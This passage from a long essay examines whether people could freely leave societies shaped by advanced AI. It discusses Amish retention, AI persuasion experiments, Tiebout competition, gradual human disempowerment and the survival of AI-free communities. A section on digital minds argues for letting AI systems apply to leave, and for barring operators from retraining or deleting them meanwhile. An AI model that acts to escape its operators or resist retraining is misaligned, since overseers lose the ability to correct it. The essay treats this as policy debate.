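C might not qualify for this protection. The U.S. Supreme Court said a way of life based on purely secular considerations would not qualify, and gave Henry Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond as an example. Parents who refused AI for philosophical reasons would therefore have had no exemption. Douglas disagreed with this too, because the Court had already protected sincere non-religious beliefs in conscientious-objector cases.

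Douglas also cited Hostetler's finding that 30 per cent of people left one Pennsylvania church, and other reports of rates up to 50 per cent. Losses were very small in some districts and considerable in others. Scholars of the Amish now generally estimate that about 85 per cent or more of young people join the church.

High retention could mean that Amish life is good or that leaving is hard. The timing of baptism helps a little to tell these apart. Young people accept the church's obligations at baptism, in late adolescence. Those who leave before then can usually stay in touch with their families, whereas the church may shun those who leave afterwards. Young people therefore have a few years when leaving would do relatively little harm to their relationships, and most still join. This is good evidence that many of them want to. But those years come after school has ended, when finding work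 or training outside the community is already hard. A society that wanted to give its young people a real choice could copy the Amish waiting period and pay for schooling during it.

### How advanced AI could change exit costs

The rulers of the village with 20 nurses would do best by setting a separate burden for each person, but they would have to know everyone's exit cost. An AI system with access to messages, bank records and medical files could estimate it. The system might also detect that a whole family was planning to leave together, which is often much easier for each of them than leaving alone. Ramsahoye imagines states that use AI to screen everything crossing their digital borders and, in the extreme case, design members who will never want to leave. These are speculations, although rulers could attempt crude estimates of exit costs with records that many governments already hold.

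The evidence on persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. For comparison, other participants had a conversation that was not about politics.

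AI changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the non-political conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

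AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

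Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A view about policy is also much easier to change than a decision to leave home. The models in the first three experiments all tried to persuade people by supplying information, so the results are weak evidence about the propaganda Ramsahoye fears, which would be tailored to individual personalities.

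But a society's own AI could talk to its members every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues want researchers to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. They also point out that the companies that build and control the models can decide which positions they argue for. A's government could have its systems give long, helpful answers about the benefits of staying and short ones about life in B. Recruiters from A could use the same methods on C's young people, and C's elders would have to reply at human speed. But the participants in the experiments were talking to strangers, and AI may not do so well against persuaders whom people already know and trust, which might give the elders an advantage.

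Depending on AI could make leaving harder even if nobody intended it. Suppose a woman in society A has lived for twenty years on what AI produces, and an AI system acts as her doctor and tutor and keeps her records. A gives her 50 a year. Society B would give her 20, because she has no skills that B needs. If leaving would cost her 100, that is equivalent to 10 a year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, so A could cut her income from 50 to 10 before she would leave. A right to take her records and a copy of the AI system with her would reduce her exit cost but would not raise B's offer.

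AI could also make leaving easier. Automatic translation would help people who speak only their own society's language, remote work would let some people keep their jobs, and an AI adviser could explain another society's rules on housing and qualifications. If such help cut the farmer's loss of work and training from 25 to 10 and his loss of language and local knowledge from 10 to 2, his total loss from leaving would fall from 100 to 77. The mother would gain proportionally less, since most of what she would lose is her family. A member of an AI-free society might be unable to use any of this help until she had left, unless someone outside offered it at the border.

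### Exit for digital minds

AI systems might one day be members of societies themselves. Nobody knows whether any of them have interests, and a system without interests cannot be a captive. But *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that if some do, or if digital minds (software that thinks and perhaps feels) come to make up most of the population, it becomes unclear what counts as exit. The survey describes a similar problem with interstellar travel. Someone who set out for a society 50 light-years away would be relying on news that was 50 years old, and the journey would take at least 50 more, so the society would have had at least a century to change before she arrived.

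Copying removes much of the pressure that leaving puts on rulers. When a human engineer moves from society A to society B, A loses her. If a digital engineer sends a copy of itself to B, A still has the original and gains no new reason to treat it well. A could delete its version, but B would find it hard to check that A had not kept a backup. Some people would also doubt whether the mind that arrived was the one that had asked to leave.

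A society's operators might alter a digital mind so that it no longer wanted to leave, and it could then sincerely tell an inspector that it was content. Digital minds would need something like Nozick's ban on imagining people who want to be slaves. The rule would be hard to write, because developers shape what a system wants whenever they train it. It might at least forbid developers to retrain a system that had already asked to leave.

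Switching an AI system off is an even simpler way to stop it from leaving, because it then cannot ask to go. A system that does leave needs computers to run on, and somebody in society B has to pay for them. If a thousand copies of a system applied at the same time, B could reasonably offer them only one place.

An AI system escaping mistreatment may also look exactly like an attacker. Hugging Face, for example, had good reason to shut out OpenAI's agents. A cautious arrangement would let a system apply to a tribunal outside A while still contained, and would forbid A to alter or delete the system until the tribunal had decided. The tribunal would need a way to tell whether a request reflects a real interest or is only well written, and nobody has one yet.

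### Finding out who would leave

Researchers could choose 1,000 adults in C at random and offer each a grant to leave, a guaranteed place in B, and the right to return within two years. If 20 left when 10 would have gone anyway, most members probably want to stay. If 400 left, the difficulty of leaving was keeping many of them there. Offering different amounts to different people would give a rough measure of exit costs, and comparing women with men would test Okin's argument directly. The researchers would have to make some offers to whole families, because a grant can't make up for losing one's family, and others to wives without their husbands' knowledge.

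That experiment could not show how much of people's wish to stay came from never having known anything else. Teenagers in C could spend a year in B, with a place kept for them at home, and researchers could compare their later choices with those of teenagers who had stayed. Amish districts already offer a natural comparison, since they lose very different shares of their young people. If districts with more schooling lost more members, Douglas would have been right that schooling gives children a choice, and Hostetler's warning about what high school would do to the community would also look right.

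A useful trial of AI persuasion would last months instead of minutes and follow a real decision, such as whether to move to another town. Some participants would talk only to a system that favoured staying, and others would also talk to one that favoured leaving. If the second system largely cancelled the first one's effect, a right to consult outside advisers would be very valuable to people in A.

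Kukathas would not have to change his view whatever the results of the grants, because he denies that the difficulty of leaving makes a person less free. A guarantor that agreed with him would only have to keep the border open, while one that agreed with Okin would also have to deal with schools, marriages and property.

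## Does competition favour better societies?

Even if everyone could afford to leave their society, people might still move to worse ones. Supporters of the ideal expect that when societies compete for members, those that give people what they value will grow and the rest will shrink. The standard version of this idea comes from Charles Tiebout's article about local government in the United States.

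### Towns that compete for households

Economists in the 1950s doubted that any market could reveal how much people want public goods such as parks and police. Someone asked what a park is worth to him has a reason to understate it, because he hopes to pay less tax and still enjoy the park. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that local spending is different because a household can choose its town. A couple who move somewhere with high taxes and good schools show that they want the schools enough to pay for them.

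Suppose two towns each have 50 families with children and 50 retired couples. A good school costs a town £500,000 a year however many children attend, or £5,000 per household. Each family values the school at £8,000 a year and each retired couple at £1,000. The school would be worth only £450,000 a year to a mixed town, which is less than it costs. Now suppose one town offers the school and the tax, and the other offers neither. The families gather in the first town, where the school is now worth £800,000 a year and each family is £3,000 a year better off. The retired couples gather in the second and pay nothing. The households sort themselves this way without anyone having to ask them how much they value a school.

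The model relies on seven assumptions:

- People have settled wants and can move to whichever community suits them best.
- They know what every community charges and provides.
- There are many communities to choose from.
- Jobs do not restrict where people live, as if everyone lived on dividends.
- One community's services neither help nor harm people in another.
- Each community has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land or beach is in fixed supply.
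- Communities below their best size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose them.

Tiebout knew these assumptions were unrealistic. Neighbouring towns do affect each other, as when one fails to spray its elms against disease or to police its streets, and he thought serious cases might require a larger authority. Moving also costs money, so people stay in a town that suits them poorly when they would gain too little by leaving. He still thought local government might compare well with real markets, which have their own monopolies and frictions.

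Advanced AI might make the assumption about jobs more realistic, since people who live on what machines produce need not live near an employer. But while a shareholder keeps her dividends when she moves, a member of A who lives on A's output may lose her whole income if she leaves. The assumption that communities do not affect each other becomes much less realistic if a laboratory in one can start an epidemic in all of them.

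AI most weakens the assumption that communities want residents. If only 80 families lived in the town with the school, each would pay £6,250, and they would welcome 20 more families to bring each family's bill down to £5,000. Society A's members, by contrast, have the highest incomes when there are as few of them as possible. If its machines produce 50 billion a year for a million people, each person's share is 50,000, and admitting another 100,000 people would cut it to about 45,500.

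### Europe's divided states

Supporters of competition between societies often point to the rise of Europe. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, but no later power ruled much more than 20 per cent. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the single most important precondition for modern economic growth was that nothing like the Roman Empire returned.

Koyama (2021), reviewing Scheidel's book in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, explains one mechanism. Europe's medieval rulers were too weak to tax as they pleased, so they had to bargain with their nobles, and parliaments grew out of the bargaining. A Cato Institute review quotes Scheidel on another mechanism, the "exit options" that rival states offered to minorities, dissidents and capital, and adds that traders could choose between routes, which pushed down tolls.

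The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises competition for scholars. *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr, 2017) describes how in 1666 both Louis XIV of France and John II Casimir of Poland offered well-paid posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani. The Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr adds that no single ruler could control thinkers who could move around the continent.

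Political division alone could have held scholars back by leaving each with a small audience. A book on astronomy takes the same work to write whether fifty people read it or five thousand. According to an essay on VoxEU, an economics website, European scholars avoided this problem because they shared Latin and the heritage of one Church. Europe thus had many governments but something close to a single market for ideas, unlike a world of sealed cultures.

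Competition also took the form of war. According to Mokyr, Europe's states fought each other almost constantly, and the weapons and methods they developed helped them to conquer and enslave people on other continents. Those people suffered much of the harm from European rivalry and had no say in it. Koyama estimates that England and France each had about 2 per cent of their populations under arms in 1695, compared with about 0.5 per cent in China in 1700. But unity did not guarantee safety. Wars were more common in Europe, but the most devastating wars before modern times took place in China.

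Scholars disagree about how much political division contributed to growth. Kenneth Pomeranz gives more weight to the land and resources that Europeans took overseas, though Scheidel answers that rivalry between states drove them there. Tonio Andrade points out that China too was often divided and at war before 1683. Koyama finds Scheidel fairly persuasive, but says that nobody can yet measure how much division mattered and that historians have studied India and the Middle East much less closely than Europe and China. He also notes that many parts of western Europe remained behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after the Roman Empire fell. If competition takes that long to make people rich, it offers little to the generations who live before then.

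The framework bans war, and Europe's history cannot show what rivalry would have achieved without war. Rulers wanted mathematicians partly to improve their artillery, and Galileo designed a military compass for aiming it. In peacetime, rulers might have spent less on mathematicians, or they might have had more money for science. The rich city-states of Greece and Italy attracted predatory neighbours and eventually could not afford to defend themselves, which suggests that a ban on war would at least have helped small societies. But the Grand Duke outbid two kings for Viviani because he could not replace him. A's rulers would have let Viviani go, because their AI systems could do mathematics as well as any person.

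### Taxes and special zones

Governments compete more openly for companies than for people. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that opposes tax havens, says Tiebout's article has arguably become the main intellectual foundation for the idea that countries should have competitive taxes. But companies are only loosely comparable to Tiebout's households, which used the schools they paid for, because a multinational can often report its profits in a low-tax country while its staff, customers and lorries stay where they were.

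Suppose two countries each have company profits of 100 and tax them at 30 per cent, collecting 30 each. One cuts its rate to 20 per cent and attracts 80 of the other's profits. It then collects 36, while the other collects 6. If the second country matches the cut, the profits return and both collect 20. Each country acted sensibly, but both now have a third less to spend. Their members gain only if the governments would have wasted the money, or if lower taxes lead companies to invest and hire more.

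The average national corporate tax rate fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to under 25 per cent in the early 2020s. The United States cut its federal rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2018, and Ireland attracted many American companies with a rate of 12.5 per cent. Revenue held up better than rates did, because governments also removed exemptions and profits grew. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 per cent for large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main provisions. The countries that wanted a minimum could not hold the largest economy to it without a guarantor.

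Advanced AI could make this kind of competition more important. If machines produce most of a society's income, its rulers will care most about keeping machines, and a company can choose where to build its next data centre more easily than a farmer can move to another country. B might then use the money it once spent on schools for future workers to provide cheap electricity for computers.

Special zones compete by offering different laws. China opened four in 1980, and Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, has grown from a few hundred thousand people to more than 17 million. Shantou, another of the four, did much less well, so special rules alone do not explain Shenzhen's success. Shenzhen also competed for workers more than for members, since many of the migrants who built it could not get full local registration and the access to schools and health care that came with it.

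Charter cities go further than most zones by making many of their own rules. Ramsahoye considers them the closest thing today to a way of starting a new society. Próspera, the zone in Honduras that Buterin visited, shows how much they depend on the host country. Honduras passed a law allowing such zones in 2013, but its Congress repealed it in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera's developers had already brought an arbitration claim against Honduras for about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual output, arguing that they had been guaranteed 50 years of legal stability. The zone was still operating in 2025.

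These disputes have shown more about how secure a host's promises are than about how good Próspera's rules are. The zone is too small and its future too doubtful for anyone to conclude much from who has moved there. The disputes also show that people who never chose to join the zone have a stake in it. Residents of Crawfish Rock, a neighbouring village, feared that the zone would take their land, although the company said it would not. They could vote with their feet against it only by leaving home.

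### The people who stay

In *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy*, the philosopher Ryan Muldoon argues that outsiders like these, and people whose neighbours leave, are often left worse off by other people's choices. He likes the idea of letting communities live by different rules, because a permanent minority can otherwise lose every vote. But he objects that standard accounts treat sorting as harmless to everyone who does not take part in it.

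Americans sort themselves among local governments less than Tiebout's model suggests. In the 1960s about 20 per cent moved house each year, and now about 10 per cent do. Only about one in five of those who say they want to move does so. Young renters are the most likely to move. The most common reason people give for moving is a nicer house, and dissatisfaction with public services is among the least common. In some counties a household can choose among dozens of local governments, while in others there is only one.

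*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* offers a reply to these figures. Most shoppers don't compare prices, but shops keep prices down for everyone because some do. It uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of informed movers could put the same pressure on towns. This is a good reply if the movers and the stayers want similar things. If the movers are mostly young renters, a town can keep them with cheap flats and nightlife while it neglects its care homes.

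When people leave a community, those who stay can lose something they all still want. If 40 of the 100 families leave the town with the school, the other 60 must pay about £8,330 each. Each family values the school at only £8,000, so it closes. Muldoon describes how whole towns fail this way. Businesses close as customers leave, tax revenue falls, and those with the most money or flexibility go first. The people who remain may have liked the town's way of life best, and they lose both it and the means to move. They cannot vote against the people who left, because those people now belong to another community.

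Towns also compete for things they do not produce, such as good teachers. Rich towns can outbid poor ones for them, which makes it harder for children in the poor towns to catch up. Poor towns may charge higher tax rates and still provide less, because a school and a fire service cost much the same however little the residents earn. A visitor comparing a rich town with a poor one might conclude that the rich town had better rules when it only had richer people. The same mistake would be easy to make about A and C.

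Some groups compete by keeping others out, which gives their members what they value but leaves their neighbours with less. Muldoon notes that golf clubs often stop admitting members long before the course is full, because exclusivity is part of what they sell. American homeowners' associations sometimes build their own pools and then campaign against a public one.

Muldoon proposes help with moving costs and a service that matches people with communities and employers, but he admits that this could make the collapse of a failing town worse. Paying people to leave C would create the same problem. The grants would protect its members from bad rulers, but the nurses and farmers whom the rest rely on could also use them to leave. Muldoon suggests that two shrinking communities could merge, but he expects many people to refuse to give up their homes for a place that is only similar.

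### When societies need fewer people

Competition favours whatever makes a society strong, and until now a strong society has usually needed healthy, skilled and fairly willing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers as pay, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse his orders. Ways of life that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear, because their communities lost out to others.

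If AI can do all this work more cheaply, competition starts to favour companies and states that rely less on people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that does not. A state that relies on people to defend and run it will fall behind one that uses machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist this pressure to lose out eventually to those who give in. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power.

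Suppose A's firms can quote a price in a minute, while firms in B, which allows AI only in medicine, take a week. B loses orders, so its council lets AI handle sales. Customs officers then cannot keep up with the sales, so the council automates customs, and later it automates the army's planning because D has done so. A majority in B may support every step. But B now gets most of its revenue from machines. A month-long general strike would have cost the treasury 7.5 per cent of a year's income when taxes on wages supplied nine-tenths of its revenue, but it costs less than 1 per cent once they supply only a tenth.

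B's people could still vote, and the council could tax the machines and give everyone a comfortable income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem without solving it, because the state would have economic power over its citizens and they would have little over the state. They compare this arrangement to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Votes would also matter less if politicians relied on AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

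People's choice of society might not prevent this. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate selection between groups from selection within them in organisations that use AI. The change in an average trait is the sum of these two effects, which can have opposite signs.

Suppose societies A and B each have 100 public offices. People run 20 of the offices in A and 80 of those in B, half of the total. Newcomers prefer B, so it grows to 150 offices while A stays the same size. If the share of offices run by people stayed the same in each society, people would run 140 of the 250 offices, or 56 per cent. But if AI takes over a quarter of the human-run offices in each society, people run only 105, or 42 per cent. Human control then declines overall, even though the society with more of it attracted more members.

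Kulveit and colleagues' argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is theoretical. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People protest, organise and change laws, and fear of AI may provoke major conflict before the technology itself does. He adopts the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, because companies made rich by automation can use their money to influence both governments and public opinion.

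Jedlička's objection is stronger within one society than between several. A protest movement in B may persuade B's council to stop automating, but it won't stop A from automating unless it spreads there. If falling behind means conquest, B will probably have to copy A whatever its people think. But if the framework prevents conquest, B can accept being poorer and keep its human judges and officers. The ban on attack would then save lives and also let societies refuse some kinds of competition.

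### Too little variety, or too many walls

Robin Hanson worries that there is too little competition between cultures. In his Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, he replies to Buterin's plan for new tribes and zones. Hanson distinguishes shallow culture, such as food and clothes, from deep culture, which includes attitudes to family, fertility, death, war and democracy. Small groups can easily experiment with food, but deep habits tend to vary only between much larger groups. Several centuries of easier travel, trade and conversation have made those larger groups more alike.

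Deep habits may also work only in combination. A rule that everyone marries young might fail in a modern city but succeed in a community that also provides cheap housing, early work and help from grandparents. To find out, somebody has to try the whole combination for several generations. Hanson therefore thinks cultural innovation requires many new "cults", isolated enough to keep their children as members and stay distinctive. He considers most of the communities Buterin celebrates far too open for this, and doubts that even a hundred times as many would be enough.

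Hanson is more hopeful about new forms of government, because people can often see which rule changed and what followed. Europe's history gives him some support, since its states had different governments while their scholars shared much of their culture. He hopes that better governments might then repair the way cultures evolve, but he predicts that modern civilisation will decline and that descendants of groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) will replace it.

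His post does not measure how much variety exists or is needed. He also judges cultures largely by how well they help people survive and have descendants, which is not the same as giving members what they value. A society could have large families and last for centuries while many of its women wished they had been born somewhere else. But his argument creates a problem for anyone who values variety, because the communities most likely to stay different are those that outsiders influence least.

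A community that filters what its members read and restricts who crosses its border protects its culture, but it also traps its members, silences internal critics and prevents people from learning about better ways to live. If it removes these barriers, an attractive or aggressive culture from outside may absorb it. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem in a subsection of Ramsahoye's article. The barriers can spread without anyone planning it, since communities without them may be the ones that disappear.

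Aggarwal thinks the solution, if there is one, is to make defences selective. C might block advertisements and AI companions that nobody had requested, but let any member write to a cousin in A and read the reply. That would keep out mass persuasion without keeping people ignorant. However, the cousin might have a persuasive AI system write the reply, and a filter able to tell a cousin's honest letter from a recruiter's would have to read everyone's post. Aggarwal regards it as an open question whether selective defences can work.

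### What winning depends on

Competition between societies gives members what they value when their society needs them, when they can judge what they are getting, and when the society has no easier way to win. Florence kept Viviani by treating him well. A town that needs 20 more families has a similar reason to run a good school. But a country can attract companies with low taxes, an army can take land by force, and an AI-made film can win attention within minutes, all without making anyone's life better.

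Advanced AI removes a society's need for members, but the framework could restore it. Suppose each person owned a share of the income from the world's machines and could take it to any society that would admit her. If the share were worth 50,000 a year and she paid a fifth of it in tax, A would gain 10,000 a year by admitting her and lose the same amount if she left. Everyone would then live on dividends, as Tiebout assumed. But someone would have to make A give part of its income to people in C and D, and Nozick's minimal authority could not do that. C's members might also refuse to live on the output of machines they had renounced.

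Researchers could test the main claims before anyone attempts something so ambitious. They could offer moving grants to randomly chosen households in some towns and see whether those towns improved their services or entered the decline that Muldoon describes. They could also compare the results in counties with one local government and counties with a hundred. To test the argument about AI, they could check whether governments spend less on schools and show less respect for protest as their revenue shifts from wages to automated industry. Kulveit and colleagues also want statistics on AI's share of output and on how many major company decisions AI systems make.

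Hanson's claim would take longer to test, because researchers would have to follow many new communities, with different amounts of outside contact, until the founders' grandchildren had grown up. If some of the open communities kept most of their young people and remained distinctive, Aggarwal's selective defences would look realistic. If only the closed ones did, a guarantor that opened every border to protect children's choices would gradually reduce the number of different societies children could choose from.

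## Can societies without advanced AI survive beside those with it?

C could disappear even if nobody tried to recruit its children. Its neighbours might grow rich enough to buy up its farmland at a price they would hardly notice. The ideal is meant to give people a choice about AI, but that choice means little if no society that refuses AI can last.

### Why people would refuse

Some people would refuse advanced AI because they want their work to matter. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that work gives people an income and a sense that others would miss them. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse. Once computers can do everything that growth requires, the same stoppage would hardly affect the economy. A teacher in C knows that her pupils would lose something if she stayed at home, even if A's pupils learn faster from machines.

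Others want people to stay in charge. A farmer in C who loses a boundary dispute can ask the judge to explain her ruling, and can campaign to replace her if the explanation is poor. Some would refuse advanced AI out of caution. If A's systems failed or turned on their owners, a society that could still grow food and set broken bones without them would be useful to everyone.

Some people also object to AI for religious reasons. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene describes a meeting of Haredi leaders in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026. They feared that people used to chatbots telling them what they want to hear will cope badly with friction at home. They also hold that toil is part of what makes religious study holy, so having a machine write a commentary misses the point. Better AI would strengthen this objection, even though it would answer complaints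 about mistakes.

### How far C would fall behind

Suppose A and C each start with an economy of 100. A grows by 30 per cent a year and C by 2 per cent. After ten years A produces about 1,379 and C about 122, which is 8 per cent of their joint output. After 20 years A produces about 19,000 and C about 149, or 0.8 per cent. If C's population has not changed, its people are about 50 per cent richer than when they started.

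These rates are only illustrative, and economists disagree widely about the actual ones. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, among others, about growth in the United States. The median economist expected 2.5 per cent a year, or 3.5 per cent if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 in that second case as 1 to 7 per cent.

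Individual economists give both lower and higher estimates. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Anton Korinek, whose model allows productivity growth above 18 per cent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as 30 per cent a year in the world economy, and gives about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century.

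| A's yearly growth | Basis | C's share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | Acemoglu's estimate added to C's 2% | 49.7% |
| 3.5% | Median economist, rapid AI progress | 43% |
| 7% | Top of the economists' range | 28% |
| 18% | Korinek's model | 5% |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 0.8% |

C's prospects therefore differ greatly between the first row and the last. One reason the economists gave for modest growth was that businesses adopt new tools slowly, but A has already automated everything, so it probably belongs somewhere below the median economist's row. More evidence about what AI can do may not narrow the range much, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would progress.

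### What the gap does to C

In each of these cases, C does not become poorer than it was. It runs into trouble when it needs something that A also wants, or when A does something whose effects C cannot keep out.

Defence is the most obvious problem. If A spent 1 per cent of its output on arms in year 20, it would spend 190, more than C's entire output. C would then need either a protector or defences that work against a much richer attacker.

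C may also lose its land and energy without anyone attacking it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that farmers in Texas, where developers plan at least 248 data centres, fear losing out in competition for land, water and electricity. Tom's Hardware describes a Kentucky family that refused $26 million for 600 acres, about seven times the going price. To keep its land, C would need every landowner, and later every heir, to refuse such offers. Refusing may not be enough if the government taxes land at its market price, because an owner's tax could rise sevenfold while his harvest stays the same.

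Young people may leave C simply because A is so much richer. How many people C can lose without shrinking depends on how many children its couples have. If couples have two children each and 85 per cent of the children stay, every generation is 15 per cent smaller than the last, and after four generations C has about half its people. With five children per couple, C could lose more than half of each generation without shrinking. An AI-free society may therefore need large families to maintain its population.

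Finally, refusing AI does not protect C from what others do with it. An engineered disease could cross the border, and A's data centres could drain a river that C uses. Smaller harms would come from ordinary dealings with outsiders. If the only bank that serves C replaced its clerks with an AI system, C's members would have to use the system or give up the bank.

### Gains from trade and a living wage

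A common reply is that C could always trade with A. Suppose a machine in A can make 100 radios or 20 chairs in an hour, while a carpenter in C can make one radio or two chairs. The machine is faster at both, but A gives up five radios for every chair it makes, while the carpenter gives up only half a radio. If she sells chairs to A for two radios each, A saves three radios per chair, and she gets four radios for an hour's work instead of one.

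Economists call this comparative advantage. However good the machine is, both sides can gain from trade as long as they give up different amounts of one good to make another, but she may still not earn enough to live on. A will never give more than five radios for a chair, so she can earn at most ten radios an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. If machines push up the price of farmland until a day's food trades for 200 radios, she will go hungry even though she still gains from trading.

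Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why most people could end up earning less than they need to survive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. In the past, wages could not stay below what a worker needed to survive, because hungry workers died and employers had to compete for those who remained. If machines can do the same work, wages can fall as low as the cost of running a machine. The essay's guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

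The economist Trammell shows in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that such a fall in wages depends on assumptions people often leave out. If doubling all the workers, machines and tools would double output, robots that can replace people perfectly need not lower wages. Wages fall if the world gets crowded, so that each additional worker has less land or energy to use. In one of his examples, output is the square root of the total work done by people and robots, so when that total rises a hundredfold, one more person adds only a tenth as much output as before.

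Trammell thinks crowding is weak at present, because only a small part of output pays for natural resources. But he finds that wages could also fall if machines become so productive on their own that investors stop paying for equipment that helps people work. C might no longer be able to buy good ploughs or spare parts for its X-ray machines, because factories would earn more by making other things.

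If wages outside were so low, C could stop selling its labour and live from its own fields. Restrepo uses the same reasoning to argue that AI cannot make workers as a group worse off, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they produced before. If they earned less outside the zone than they could make inside it, moving some of them in would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them.

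Restrepo admits that the argument fails if production also needs finite resources such as land, because the zone would have to compete for them. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That helps landowners, so whether C's farmers own their valley matters more to C than any wage A might pay. Higher land prices force them out if they rent, whereas owners become richer on paper and need not change how they live.

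### The Amish

The Amish have kept their distance from modern technology for generations, and their numbers are growing quickly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates the North American Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, about 10,245 (2.5 per cent) more than a year earlier. The college gives a doubling time of about 20 years, although at the latest rate doubling would take 28. The growth comes almost entirely from large families whose children mostly join the church.

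Amish congregations, usually of 20 to 40 households, decide which technologies their members may use by asking how each would affect the community. Many forbid members to own a car but let them ride in one. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed. Many also refuse electricity from the public grid but run workshop tools on compressed air. C could make similar distinctions, such as banning AI at home and in schools while letting members see a doctor in B who uses it.

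The Amish rely on the surrounding country for much of what they don't provide themselves. They are pacifists, and the American armed forces defend them. American courts protect their farms, and their neighbours buy their furniture and food. The Amish live by their own rules, but within limits set by the American government. They pay taxes, but in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension scheme. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer still had to pay Social Security taxes for his workers. Congress later widened the exemption.

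The success of the Amish is only moderately encouraging for C, because their neighbours still want to buy what they make and are not a hundred times as rich as they are. The Amish also need more land as their population grows. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and Elizabethtown College lists fertile farmland at reasonable prices among their reasons for doing so. If data centres and automated farms bid up land prices across the continent, the Amish could no longer expand this way.

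### Peoples who refuse contact

The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, refuse all contact with outsiders. Indian law forbids anyone to approach the island, and the Sentinelese defend it themselves. The Latin America Bureau recounts that in 2018 they killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to contact them. They are also lucky that their island is small and has little that anyone wants to mine or log.

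Other isolated peoples have been less fortunate. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries. All face at least one threat to their land and survival, and 96 per cent face logging, mining or other resource extraction. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, warns that almost half could be gone within ten years. An official of an international working group on isolated peoples told Mongabay (2025) that he lacked the information to endorse that forecast, but he agreed the situation was at a tipping point.

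Protection can fail quickly. More than half of the Nahua people in Peru died after oil exploration began on their land in the early 1980s, and about half of the Murunahua died in the 1990s after illegal loggers forced contact on them, according to Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples*. Most of the deaths came from diseases to which they had no immunity. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often protection fails, partly because outsiders learn about many of these groups only when something threatens them.

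C's people would have ordinary immunity to disease and could hire lawyers, so they would be much less vulnerable than isolated peoples. But protection could fail them for the same reasons. International law already bars outsiders from isolated peoples' land, since people who refuse contact cannot consent to anything, but governments often don't enforce it. Critics told PBS that governments give these peoples low priority because they don't vote and their land is valuable. India keeps visitors away from the Sentinelese, which requires it to give up little, yet it plans a huge port on Great Nicobar that threatens the Shompen, another mostly uncontacted people.

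### Communities that ban AI now

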